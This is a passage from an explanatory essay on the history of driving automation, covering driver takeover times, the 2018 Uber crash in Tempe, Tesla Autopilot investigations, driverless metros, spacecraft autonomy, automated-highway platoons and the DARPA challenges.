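Of the 32 drivers, one was already steering by hand, and none of the other 31 kept the car in its lane. Those 31 took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to react by steering, while accident experts expect 0.6 to 1.2 seconds from a surprised driver in manual control. They spent some of the extra time moving their hands back to the wheel. The warning to take over appeared a third of a second after the car had crossed the centre line, and every driver reported noticing the danger from the car's position. The conditions were favourable because the drivers were young, had no second task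 and could see a car coming towards them.

The same drivers also experienced "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The right response is to press the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override the braking, even though half of the group had read instructions modelled on real manuals. Bainbridge would have predicted much the same result, because ordinary driving never teaches people to press the accelerator during an emergency stop.

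Real cars also gave drivers little or no warning in tests on a track in Chengdu. For *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues drove two level 2 models into bends and towards stationary obstacles. Neither car issued a takeover request, so the researchers counted ordinary warnings as requests. In the bends, lane-departure warnings came between 0.42 and 0.79 seconds before the car left its lane, and lane-keeping switched off at the same moment as the warning. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 14 metres in 0.42 seconds. Neither car recognised or warned of an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box at 60 kilometres an hour.

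*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the fullest account of how much time drivers need to take over. It reviews 100 articles on level 3 driving, in which the car does issue a request to take over. Takeover time is measured from that request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent. In one large collection of results, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table converts some of these times into distance at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour).

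| Time | What it represents | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Roughly the lane-departure warning on the Chengdu track | 15 m |
| 2.72 s | Mean of the study averages for takeover time | 82 m |
| 5 s | Shortest warning that researchers have recommended | 150 m |
| 7 s | Warning commonly used in experiments | 210 m |
| 19.79 s | Slowest study average | 594 m |

The 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for design because the times have a long tail of people who need much more than the average. Li and colleagues add it to the 1.40 seconds that their experienced test drivers had left before impact when they took over, which gives a minimum of 4.12 seconds for avoiding an obstacle. A warning of that length would be enough for a typical driver but too short for many others. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, which averaged 6 seconds in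 the studies they compared. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, so a longer warning isn't always better. They may also touch the wheel before they understand the situation.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to drive the whole route and employed a safety driver to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's records.

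| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looked down towards her telephone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and held back its braking for one second |
| About 1 | The safety driver looked up |
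| 0.2 | An alert sounded and the car began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver started to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. This early detection did not help because the software discarded an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object. Each time, it treated Herzberg as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane, so it never predicted that she would walk across the road.

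Uber had also removed most of the car's emergency braking. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber switched them off whenever its own system was driving. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, because the engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash. Otherwise it would slow gradually and sound an alert, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle these cases, but the system didn't alert her when the one-second wait began.

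The safety driver was alone in the car. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, while General Motors' subsidiary Cruise kept two. The NTSB found that Uber's change gave the remaining person more to do and removed a safeguard. A camera in the cabin recorded the driver throughout the trip, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. The footage showed her looking down for long periods, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme.

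The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road, and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The driver had put the phone in place at the start of the trip, so the decline in attention over time that Mackworth found can't be the main explanation, and trust in a car that usually coped fits the facts better.

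Afterwards Uber put a second person back in its cars, monitored their attention in real time and kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. Fortune reported that the company told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

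In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

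The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. The safety driver had working controls and a clear duty, and she spent much of the trip looking at a screen, so blaming her was justified. But she hadn't chosen the one-second delay, turned off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or removed the second operator from the car. The NTSB divided responsibility between her and those decisions, while the criminal courts dealt only with her conduct.

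### Tesla's drivers

Uber's safety driver had training, wages and written procedures, whereas Tesla gives a similar job to its customers. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within a lane, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles turns, junctions and city streets. Both are level 2 systems, so the driver must watch the road at all times.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. Its staff had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside about half because the data were insufficient or Autopilot had played no relevant part, which left 467. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to hit less hard. The hazard had been visible for 5 seconds or more in 59 crashes, and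 in 19 of those for 10 seconds or more, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a lot of freedom but did little to keep them engaged. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. Without a figure for the miles people drove safely on Autopilot, this count can't establish whether its users crash more often than other drivers. In the crashes where supervision failed, drivers didn't react to things in plain view.

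Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out new software with more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and a suspension for those who repeatedly ignored the warnings. In April 2024 the agency began examining whether this was enough. Crashes had continued in updated cars, and owners could decline or reverse part of the update.

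The regulator then opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In October 2025 it opened another, covering nearly 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had driven through red lights and into the wrong lanes. Errors like these are hard for a supervising driver to correct in time. As the car approaches a red light, the driver has to decide whether it will brake late or not at all, and waiting to find out may use up the distance needed to stop.

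### Is the interface to blame?

In *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed poor feedback for the trouble that critics attributed to automation itself. Suppose an aircraft slowly starts to pull to one side. A human co-pilot who had to hold the controls further and further over would soon mention it. An autopilot makes the same correction without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit, and the crew must then take over an aircraft that is already close to going out of control. Norman concluded that automation was advanced enough to take over from people but too limited to keep them informed, and that designers could fix this by making machines report as a good colleague does.

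Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Accidents support both of them. Gouraud and colleagues write that before an airliner crashed near Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots had chosen the wrong unit for their descent and so commanded a much steeper one than they intended. The selector button showed which unit was in use, but the display did not.

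The Tempe crash also supports Norman's case for more feedback about the machine. Uber's software tracked something ahead for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision, and a simple tone for "unidentified object" might have made the driver look up. The Chengdu track is further evidence, since the warnings there came too late to help. Mackworth's finding that feedback kept his observers alert supports Norman as well, although that feedback was about the observers' own performance.

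The Autopilot crashes are harder for him to explain, because drivers need to be looking through the windscreen, not at a better display, to notice a stationary vehicle that has been in view for ten seconds. Carmakers have therefore added feedback in the other direction, from the driver to the car. The older method checks for hands on the steering wheel. Under the European rules that Paula and colleagues reproduced in their simulator, a driver can let go for 15 seconds before the first reminder, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 450 metres in that time. Newer cars have a camera that follows the driver's head or eyes.

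Cameras detect inattention better than steering-wheel sensors do. When the American Automobile Association compared the two on the road in 2022, camera systems warned an inattentive driver about 50 seconds sooner on average. Drivers who tried to cheat could still defeat both kinds for minutes at a time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, followed drivers new to Autopilot and found that they quickly learned the timing of the reminders. They would nudge the wheel to silence the reminder, then often go back to what they had been doing.

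A camera also measures where the driver's eyes point, which isn't the same as attention. In early 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver's gaze, ran into stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with driving while drunk, which BlueCruise's camera was not meant to detect. Better feedback in both directions would prevent some failures of supervision, probably including many of the worst, but the driver would still have the job Bainbridge described, which is to stay ready for hours to do something that is rarely needed.

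### Asking people who have stopped watching

Level 3 lets the person read or watch a film, so they no longer have to keep watch for rare events, which Mackworth's observers did badly. The person is still the fallback, which makes sense if the car can detect its limits early enough. It can plan for the end of a motorway or for worsening rain, and alert the person in time to take over.

Taking over, the other half of Bainbridge's problem, is harder at level 3 than for an attentive driver at level 2, because the level 3 driver hasn't been following the traffic and has to work out what it is doing from scratch. And if a sensor breaks or the software misreads an object, and the system doesn't detect the fault, the driver, who isn't watching the road, gets no request to take over.

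Carmakers dealt with this by keeping level 3 slow. In 2021 Honda became the first to offer it, with 100 cars for lease in Japan that could drive themselves in motorway traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, for use on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and later raised the limit to 95. BMW followed in 2024 with a system limited to 60. Drive Pilot gives the driver about ten seconds to respond, during which a car going 60 kilometres an hour travels 167 metres. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes to a stop and switches on its hazard lights. Such a car has much of the equipment that level 4 needs, but its owner can use the automated driving only in good weather and on certain roads.

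In January 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes-Benz was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive. The company focused instead on a level 2 system for city streets, which requires the driver to watch the road. General Motors still plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways. Google had abandoned shared driving much earlier, after a trial in which its employees stopped paying attention.

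## Which vehicles ran without a driver before 2004, and why did cars not follow?

Trains were carrying passengers without drivers decades before Google's trial. Their designers closed off the track so that very little could happen on it, which meant they didn't need a machine that could cope with everything a driver might meet. Engineers tried for about forty years to give cars similar protection.

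### Trains on closed tracks

In February 1981 a driverless line opened in Kobe, Japan, linking the city centre to an artificial island in the harbour. Japan Trains Live gives its length as 6.4 kilometres, with nine stations. Attendants rode on the trains until August 1982. *An Update of the ATS and AFC Systems for Kobe Portliner* (Yamamoto and Nakazumi, 2012) calls it the world's first driverless people mover, which is true only on a narrow definition. The U.S. Department of Transportation had begun a project in Morgantown, West Virginia, in 1969, and from 1975 its small automated cars carried students between the university's campuses on their own guideway. Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro called VAL in 1983.

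The Kobe line runs above the streets, so no car or pedestrian can cross it. Every station has full-height platform doors, which open only when a train has stopped behind them. People therefore can't fall or climb onto the track from the platform, and the train needs no equipment to detect them there.

Signalling keeps the trains apart. In the traditional arrangement, engineers divide the track into blocks, and a train may enter a block only when trackside equipment shows that it is clear. The distance kept free has to be long enough for the train to stop. A train moving at v metres per second and braking at a metres per second squared needs

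stopping distance = v² / 2a.

Lille's trains run at 60 kilometres an hour, or 16.7 metres per second, and need about 107 metres to stop if they brake at 1.3 metres per second squared. A train must continuously receive a signal permitting it to proceed, so a cut cable or a dead transmitter stops it.

People still run the system from a control room. According to Railway Technology, staff in Lille choose the day's programme, which sets how often trains run. The computers then start up the trains and assign them their tasks. Each train reports its state every two seconds, and operators can intervene in an emergency. Staff watching a similar line in Tokyo also adjust details such as when the doors open and close, according to the Government of Japan's *Yurikamome*. This is the kind of supervisory control that Sheridan and Hennessy described.

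Before the Lille line opened, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Interim assessment of the VAL automated guideway transit system* reviewed its test programme and concluded that the system could run safely "under all perceivable conditions". That claim makes sense for a closed line, where engineers can list the conditions and test them. Pinto objects to doing the same for an open road because nobody can list all the conditions a car might meet there.

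A metro train can also deal with most surprises by stopping. The software can brake without first identifying the problem, the train behind will stop too, and staff in the control room can take their time working out what is wrong. Bainbridge recommended this response where stopping is simple and causes few problems. That is not always the case, since a train stopped in a smoky tunnel needs people to get the passengers out.

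The approach has worked well enough that driverless metros are now common. Railway PRO's *Study* counts more than 2,300 kilometres of metro line that can run with no staff on board. Most of it has kept the physical protection. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported that 85 per cent of stations on such lines had platform doors.

### Spacecraft

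Spacecraft had no drivers on board for a different reason, and their distance from Earth limited how much people could control them from the ground. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. In 1970 and 1971 a Soviet crew on Earth remotely drove the rover Lunokhod 1 some 10 kilometres across the Moon, using a slow succession of still pictures. Because signals had to travel both ways, at least 2.6 seconds passed between something happening in front of the rover and the rover responding to the crew's command.

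A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a spacecraft there in real time. When Viking 1 landed in July 1976, the delay was about 19 minutes, and the final descent by parachute and rocket took about two minutes. The lander measured its height and speed by radar and controlled its engines accordingly. Engineers had chosen the landing site, but the lander was already on the ground by the time they heard that the descent had begun.

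NASA's Sojourner rover, which reached Mars in 1997, shows how people and software divided the work when there was more time. Operators planned the route by studying stereo pictures of the ground and choosing points for the rover to drive to. Sojourner then controlled its own movement, driving a few centimetres at a time and stopping to project stripes of laser light onto the ground ahead. When a rock bent the stripes, the cameras detected the bend and the software steered the rover around the rock. Sojourner covered about 100 metres in nearly three months.

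In May 1999 NASA moved some of the planning on board as well. Its Remote Agent software ran the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of several days. Controllers sent goals, such as taking certain pictures and running the engine for a given time, and the software planned the actions, carried them out and diagnosed faults that the controllers had simulated. It had much in common with Antsaklis's three-level design. On the second day the software jammed because two parts of the program were each waiting for the other. Engineers on the ground noticed, stopped the experiment, found the cause and resumed the experiment later that week.

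Deep Space 1 could wait for instructions from Earth. A probe in trouble usually turns its solar panels to the Sun and its antenna towards Earth, switches off non-essential systems and waits. Empty space protects it as fences protect a metro, since almost nothing will run into it in the meantime. Landings are the exception, and designers prepare for them for years. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway to wait for advice endangers itself and other people.

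### A wire in the road

Carmakers first hoped to build part of the driving system into the road. General Motors showed a vision of driverless cars at the New York World's Fair in 1939 and began testing them in the 1950s. According to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a review by a committee of American experts, the company pictured drivers reading the newspaper and drinking coffee as their cars cruised along the new Interstate highways. It was not yet promoting driverless cars as a way to improve safety or road capacity.

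General Motors worked with the electronics company RCA, whose engineers included the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin. The steering was a feedback loop. A cable under the lane carried an alternating current, and two coils at the front of the car picked up its magnetic field. If the car drifted left, the right-hand coil moved closer to the cable and its signal grew stronger. The difference between the two signals measured the error, and a motor turned the steering to reduce it. In 1958 a General Motors car followed such a cable for a mile at the company's technical centre in Michigan. For speed control, RCA buried wire loops that detected passing cars, so that equipment in the road could signal to the car behind. RCA tried some of this equipment under a public road in Nebraska.

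With 1950s electronics, a car could follow a buried cable to stay in its lane in fog, darkness or snow, but the cable couldn't help it detect a ladder lying in the lane. The loops could detect other cars, but only on roads where they had been installed, and installing them would have meant digging up thousands of miles of highway before the equipment was much use to the first customer.

The federal government paid General Motors to return to the idea in the late 1970s and choose a design that could be in use before 2000, then ended the funding in 1980. The purpose had changed by then, because cities were running out of room for new roads and engineers hoped automated cars would fit more traffic onto the existing ones.

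### Five layers of control

California's PATH programme, run by the state's university and transport department with industry, took this furthest. In *Sketch of an IVHS Systems Architecture*, Varaiya and Shladover (1991) set out how a network of automated highways might work, which they described as trading land for capital. In their five-layer design, cars would travel in platoons of up to 20, about a metre apart, with those behind the leader following under automatic control.

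| Layer | Task | Time scale | How far a decision reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Assigns each car a route and sets normal speeds for every stretch of road | About an hour, faster after an incident | The whole network |
| Link | Assigns lanes; sets target speeds and platoon sizes to prevent congestion | A few times a minute in heavy traffic | About 1,000 m |
| Platoon | Arranges for cars to join, leave and change lanes | Minutes between manoeuvres | Neighbouring platoons |
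| Regulation | Holds spacing, speed and position in the lane | About 0.3 s | One car |
| Physical | Supplies sensor readings and works the throttle, brakes and steering | Continuous | One car |

Commands pass down through the layers and information passes up. For example, the link layer gives a platoon leader a target speed, which the leader's regulation layer uses as a set point. Texaco's computer at Port Arthur had given set points to its analogue controllers in the same way, but this system has several such steps, and no person in the car takes part in any of them. Varaiya and Shladover wanted each decision made close to the information it depends on. They had each car calculate its own braking, rather than rely on a remote computer, so that the system would be more robust and need less communication.

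Suppose a car enters the highway and transmits its destination. The network layer assigns it a route, and the link layer assigns it a lane. To reach that lane, the car's platoon layer exchanges messages with the leaders of nearby platoons until they agree to hold a space open. The regulation layer then steers the car into the space. The car next requests to join the platoon ahead, speeds up, and switches from tracking a target speed to holding a fixed gap. Near its exit, it must request a split from its platoon leader, because only a car travelling alone may change lanes.

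The followers also need more data than the distance to the car in front. In one of the control laws that Varaiya and Shladover consider, each follower uses that distance, the speed of the car ahead, and the speed and acceleration of the leader. If the leader brakes, the twentieth car receives that data by radio at once and can respond before the slowdown passes through the 18 cars between them. At 30 updates a second, the measurements for a 20-car platoon total only about 10,000 bits a second.

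Varaiya and Shladover state that their design assumes normal conditions. They treat accidents and breakdowns as a separate problem, where the aim is to limit damage rather than move the most traffic, and leave the procedures to a later paper. They believed they could extend the design to cover emergencies, perhaps with separate rules that override the normal ones, though they expected failures to constrain the physical layout of the road. This order of work was reasonable for a research proposal, but the builders of the Lille metro had protected the track before removing the driver, and their signalling was mainly for handling failures.

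### How many cars fit in a lane?

The case for platoons rests on a short calculation. Let n be the number of cars in a platoon, L the length of a car, s the gap between cars, D the gap between platoons and v the speed. Each platoon, with the space in front of it, takes up nL + (n − 1)s + D metres of lane, so

cars per hour = 3,600 × v × n / (nL + (n − 1)s + D).

A platoon of twenty cars, each 5 metres long and 1 metre apart, occupies 119 metres, or 179 metres including a 60-metre gap before the next platoon. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), a platoon passes every 7.2 seconds, so the lane carries about 10,000 cars an hour, compared with roughly 2,000 with human drivers.

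That is a factor of five, whereas Varaiya and Shladover claimed three or four for the same spacing and warned that their figures came from unverified models of traffic flow. The simple sum ignores entry, exit and lane changes, which reduce the flow because a car has to leave its platoon to make them. A car travelling alone needs 65 metres of lane, its own length plus the 60-metre gap, while a car in a full platoon needs about 9. If one car in ten is alone at any moment, the flow drops to about 6,200 cars an hour, close to three times the figure for human drivers. If every car travelled alone with that gap, the lane would carry fewer than 1,400 an hour, less than it carries with human drivers.

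The 60-metre gap may also be too short. Varaiya and Shladover mention a strict test in which the platoon in front brakes at 1.0 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared) and the one behind at only 0.3 g. At 25 metres per second, the stopping distances differ by 74 metres before any allowance for reaction time. Widening the gap to 74 metres would reduce the lane's capacity only slightly, to about 9,300 cars an hour.

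A gap of 1 metre inside the platoon looks much more alarming. No metro would allow it, because the following car couldn't stop if the one in front hit something solid. The argument in its favour is that cars so close together can't build up much difference in speed before they touch. If the front car brakes harder than the one behind by Δa, and both are still moving, they collide with a difference in speed of

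√(2 × Δa × s).

With Δa at 3 metres per second squared, cars 1 metre apart collide at a relative speed of about 2.4 metres per second, or 9 kilometres an hour. At a gap of 10 metres, the figure is 28 kilometres an hour. Very short and very long gaps are therefore safer than those in between, at least when the cars react almost instantly. Later computer models partly supported this. The Transportation Research Board reports that cars in platoons collided more often than automated cars that cooperated at longer distances, but less often at high speed. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a low-speed bump between two cars in a line of 20, all doing 90 kilometres an hour, could push one of them out of its lane.

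Varaiya and Shladover also considered leaving people at the wheel and giving them better information and driver aids. They estimated that this would raise capacity by no more than 15 per cent, because human reactions would still limit it. On their figures, an automated highway was worth building only if people did none of the driving.

### San Diego, 1997

In 1991 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway, with a road or test track in operation by 1997. The department formed a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and PATH, which began work in 1994. The federal government was to pay up to 80 per cent of the costs, at about $20 million a year for seven years. According to Government Technology, the goal was for the public to be using automated highways by 2020.

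The consortium gave its demonstration in August 1997, on 7.6 miles of car-pool lanes near San Diego. Concrete barriers separated the lanes from other traffic. PATH ran eight Buick saloons in a platoon, and California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* describes how they worked. Sensors under the bumpers detected magnets buried every 4 feet along the centre of the lane. The engineers could also encode information, such as the next bend, by alternating the magnets' poles. Each car measured the distance to the car ahead by radar, and received that car's speed and acceleration, and the leader's, by radio 50 times a second. The cars stayed 6.5 metres apart, to within 10 centimetres when cruising and 20 centimetres when speeding up or slowing down. One car left the platoon, drove alone for a mile and rejoined at the back.

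PATH calculated that platoons like these could carry 5,700 cars an hour at 65 miles an hour, then subtracted a quarter to allow for cars entering and leaving. That left 4,300, about twice what human drivers achieve but less than the factor of three or four. The demonstration couldn't test this estimate because the lanes had no junctions along the way. The platoon started from a standstill and stopped together at the end.

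Each Buick had somebody in the driver's seat. PATH published a photograph of one of its engineers reading a newspaper there at nearly 40 miles an hour on a test track, much as General Motors had imagined. The software could handle several failures without the driver. If the radio failed, for example, the cars widened their gaps to as much as 15 metres. But if the mechanism working the brakes, throttle or steering failed, the car would tell its driver to intervene. At 65 miles an hour, a gap of 6.5 metres lasts 0.22 seconds, and drivers in the research reviewed by Liang and colleagues typically need more than ten times as long to take over. The other cars would have received a warning by radio and could have made room, but the driver would still have had to brake.

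Other teams showed cars that depended less on modifications to the road. Ohio State University's cars followed radar-reflective tape. Carnegie Mellon's cars and buses relied on their own sensors, and *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) lists following the road by camera among the functions demonstrated.

### Why the programme ended

The Department of Transportation withdrew its funding that December, four months after a successful demonstration. Its research budget was short because the 1991 law had expired, and it wanted to spend what it had on technology that could improve safety sooner, such as collision warnings. The Transportation Research Board's committee, whose members included Thomas Sheridan, agreed with the decision. It thought seven years was far too little time to choose a national system. It also criticised the department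 for asking the same consortium both to evaluate and to promote automated highways, and found that the consortium tended to emphasise results that favoured its project.

The practical obstacle was that automated cars needed reserved lanes to increase traffic capacity. In the consortium's models, a lane reserved for platoons carried between 2,300 and 11,000 cars an hour, compared with 2,200 for human drivers, while mixing automated cars with ordinary traffic brought little or no gain. State officials doubted that they could pay for reserved lanes, or justify taking a lane away from everyone who couldn't afford the new cars. States also had no reason to build the lanes until there were automated cars to use them, and few people would buy the cars before then. Metros could install platform doors without this problem because one company could build the track, stations and trains together and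 open them on the same day.

Cheon (2003), in *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)*, also blames the failure mainly on non-engineering problems. The consortium's members never agreed on what the system should look like, which made its costs and effects impossible to determine, and support declined. Liability was a particular worry because most crash lawsuits were between drivers, and manufacturers saw that automation might make them the defendants.

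That explanation is persuasive, but it slightly overstates how ready the technology was. The committee complained that the consortium had barely examined how people would behave in these cars. An earlier group of studies had warned that drivers must not relax completely, because a system that could compensate for total inattention would be expensive. No one had shown how a platoon would deal with debris, a burst tyre or a deer at full motorway flow. The engineers might have solved these problems with more money, but they hadn't by 1997.

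In 1991, Varaiya and Shladover feared that engineers working on a single layer would be tempted to turn it into a collision-warning product and put off the complete system. The department later made that choice deliberately, and driver assistance reached ordinary roads without new lanes.

### Cars that read ordinary roads

Other engineers tried to build a car that could follow an unmodified road by sight. Ernst Dickmanns, at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a five-tonne Mercedes van with cameras and computers. In 1987 it drove itself at up to 96 kilometres an hour along a stretch of motorway not yet open to traffic.

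Computers of the time couldn't analyse a whole video image quickly enough to steer by it, so Dickmanns's software predicted where the edges of the lane should appear in the next image and searched only small windows around those places. It calculated these predictions from a mathematical model of the road's curvature and of the van's position and movement. If an edge appeared slightly to one side of its predicted place, the software used the difference to correct the model before predicting again, as in any feedback loop.

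By 1994 his group and Mercedes-Benz had two saloon cars driving in normal traffic on a motorway near Paris, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The cars followed their lane and kept their distance, and they changed lanes once the person at the wheel approved, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In 1995 one of them travelled about 1,700 kilometres from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back, reaching 175 kilometres an hour on the German autobahn. It drove about 95 per cent of the distance automatically. The longest stretch without help was 158 kilometres, but the average was about 9 kilometres.

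Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan, crossed the United States the same summer. Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem rode in it from Pittsburgh to San Diego, 2,849 miles, and the computer steered for 98.2 per cent of the way. Its software first stretched the camera image so that the road appeared as if from above. It then straightened the picture using several possible curvatures. With the right curvature, lane markings, tyre tracks and oil stains lined up as parallel stripes, and their position showed how far the van was from the centre of the lane. The method could use any feature that ran along the road, so it also worked where the paint had worn away.

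Navlab 5 only steered, so it was at most a level 1 system on SAE International's scale. Pomerleau and Jochem worked the accelerator and brake throughout. They also had to watch for anything the camera didn't recognise, such as stationary traffic, and steer when the software couldn't handle rain, low sun or missing markings. The American figure is higher partly because the German car's computer also controlled its speed.

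Percentages of distance overstate how well these cars drove, because most miles of motorway are easy and count for as much as the difficult ones. On the American trip, a person steered the remaining 1.8 per cent, about 51 miles. Dickmanns's car averaged 9 kilometres between interventions, so at 130 kilometres an hour the person at the wheel had to act roughly every four minutes, far too often for the car to run without one.

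Neither car had a protected road or a guaranteed safe place to stop, so the person on board provided the protection that the fence, platform doors and control room provided in Lille. Both teams had still shown that a car could find its way along an ordinary motorway without cables or magnets, so nobody had to rebuild the roads first. Nobody tried to remove the person until 2004, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a desert race for vehicles with no one inside.

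## Why did self-driving car developers decide to remove the driver?

DARPA's desert race in March 2004 set a new standard for success, because a vehicle would lose the prize if a person corrected it even once. Navlab 5, which had steered itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States, would have failed that test. Ten years later, engineers who had competed under this rule were building a car with no steering wheel. The rule can't fully explain their decision to remove the driver, because they first tried to make a motorway system with a driver in charge.

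### What the races rewarded

Developers decided to remove the driver for military purposes. A defence law for the 2001 budget year set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Urmson, an engineer from Carnegie Mellon's race teams, recalls in his short history *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that in 2002 the National Research Council judged the target unachievable. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), only a few research groups were working on the hardest problems, and their prototypes often crawled. DARPA wanted vehicles that averaged 15 to 20 miles an hour and new people to build them, so it offered a million dollars for the fastest crossing of 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours.

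Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", and a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio would have met that description. But DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* required every vehicle to be unmanned and fully autonomous, with all its computing on board. Teams had to remove any remote-control equipment before the start, and they could not touch their vehicle or send it any signal during the run. They received the route, a list of waypoints with corridor widths and speed limits, two hours before departure.

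DARPA staff followed in a separate vehicle and could stop a robot but not steer it. Their only control was a radio-operated emergency stop with two settings. The normal setting made the robot halt under its own computer's control and let it continue later. The other shut down the engine, and DARPA expected to use it only on disqualified vehicles.

| Race | Course | Applicants | Finishers | Best result |
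|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 106 | 0 | 7.4 miles (Carnegie Mellon) |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 195 | 5 | 19.1 mph average (Stanford) |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 89 | 6 | Just over 4 hours (Carnegie Mellon) |

A person on board could have prevented several of the failures in 2004. One vehicle stopped on a steep hill because its software didn't apply enough throttle. Another got stuck on a rock the size of a football. A third went through a fence and couldn't find its way back. Nobody won the prize, so DARPA doubled it for the following year.

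In October 2005, at least 21 of the 23 finalists beat the previous year's best distance. DARPA (2006) lists five that completed the course, four of them within ten hours. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the agency's director compared the result to the Wright brothers' first flight.

The robots still needed a good deal of help from people. DARPA cleared the route of other traffic and used the emergency stop to keep the competitors apart. Urmson notes that when Stanford's car overtook one of Carnegie Mellon's, officials had paused the slower car, so the winner only had to drive around a stationary object.

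The November 2007 race reintroduced some traffic. *Prospect 12 (2007 Grand Challenge)*, a page by Princeton's student team PAVE, explains that DARPA considered off-road navigation solved for military purposes after 2005, while city driving remained unsolved. Carnegie Mellon University's *Urban Challenge* (2006) describes the task as a simulated military supply mission through a mock town with junctions, roundabouts and moving cars. DARPA again defined an autonomous vehicle as one with no human driver and no remote control. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, finished first, and according to DARPA, Stanford's car crossed the line 19 minutes later. The robots still obeyed only some of the rules of the road, and the race took place on a base closed to the public.

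### How the roboticists took over

Urmson writes that research money for automated driving moved towards the military after the 1997 San Diego demonstration. A team racing in the Mojave couldn't rely on buried magnets, as PATH's Buicks had, so its vehicle had to carry everything it needed. This favoured people who built mobile robots.

It also favoured machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. Stanford's winning car used its laser sensors to interpret its camera images better, which let it drive faster than it could have with lasers alone. It also learned to recognise rough ground and slow down for it. Urmson says Stanford's victory strengthened the case for machine learning in the field. The break with the past was only partial, however, because Carnegie Mellon had belonged to the highway consortium, and Urmson traces the use of learning back to its road-following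 software.

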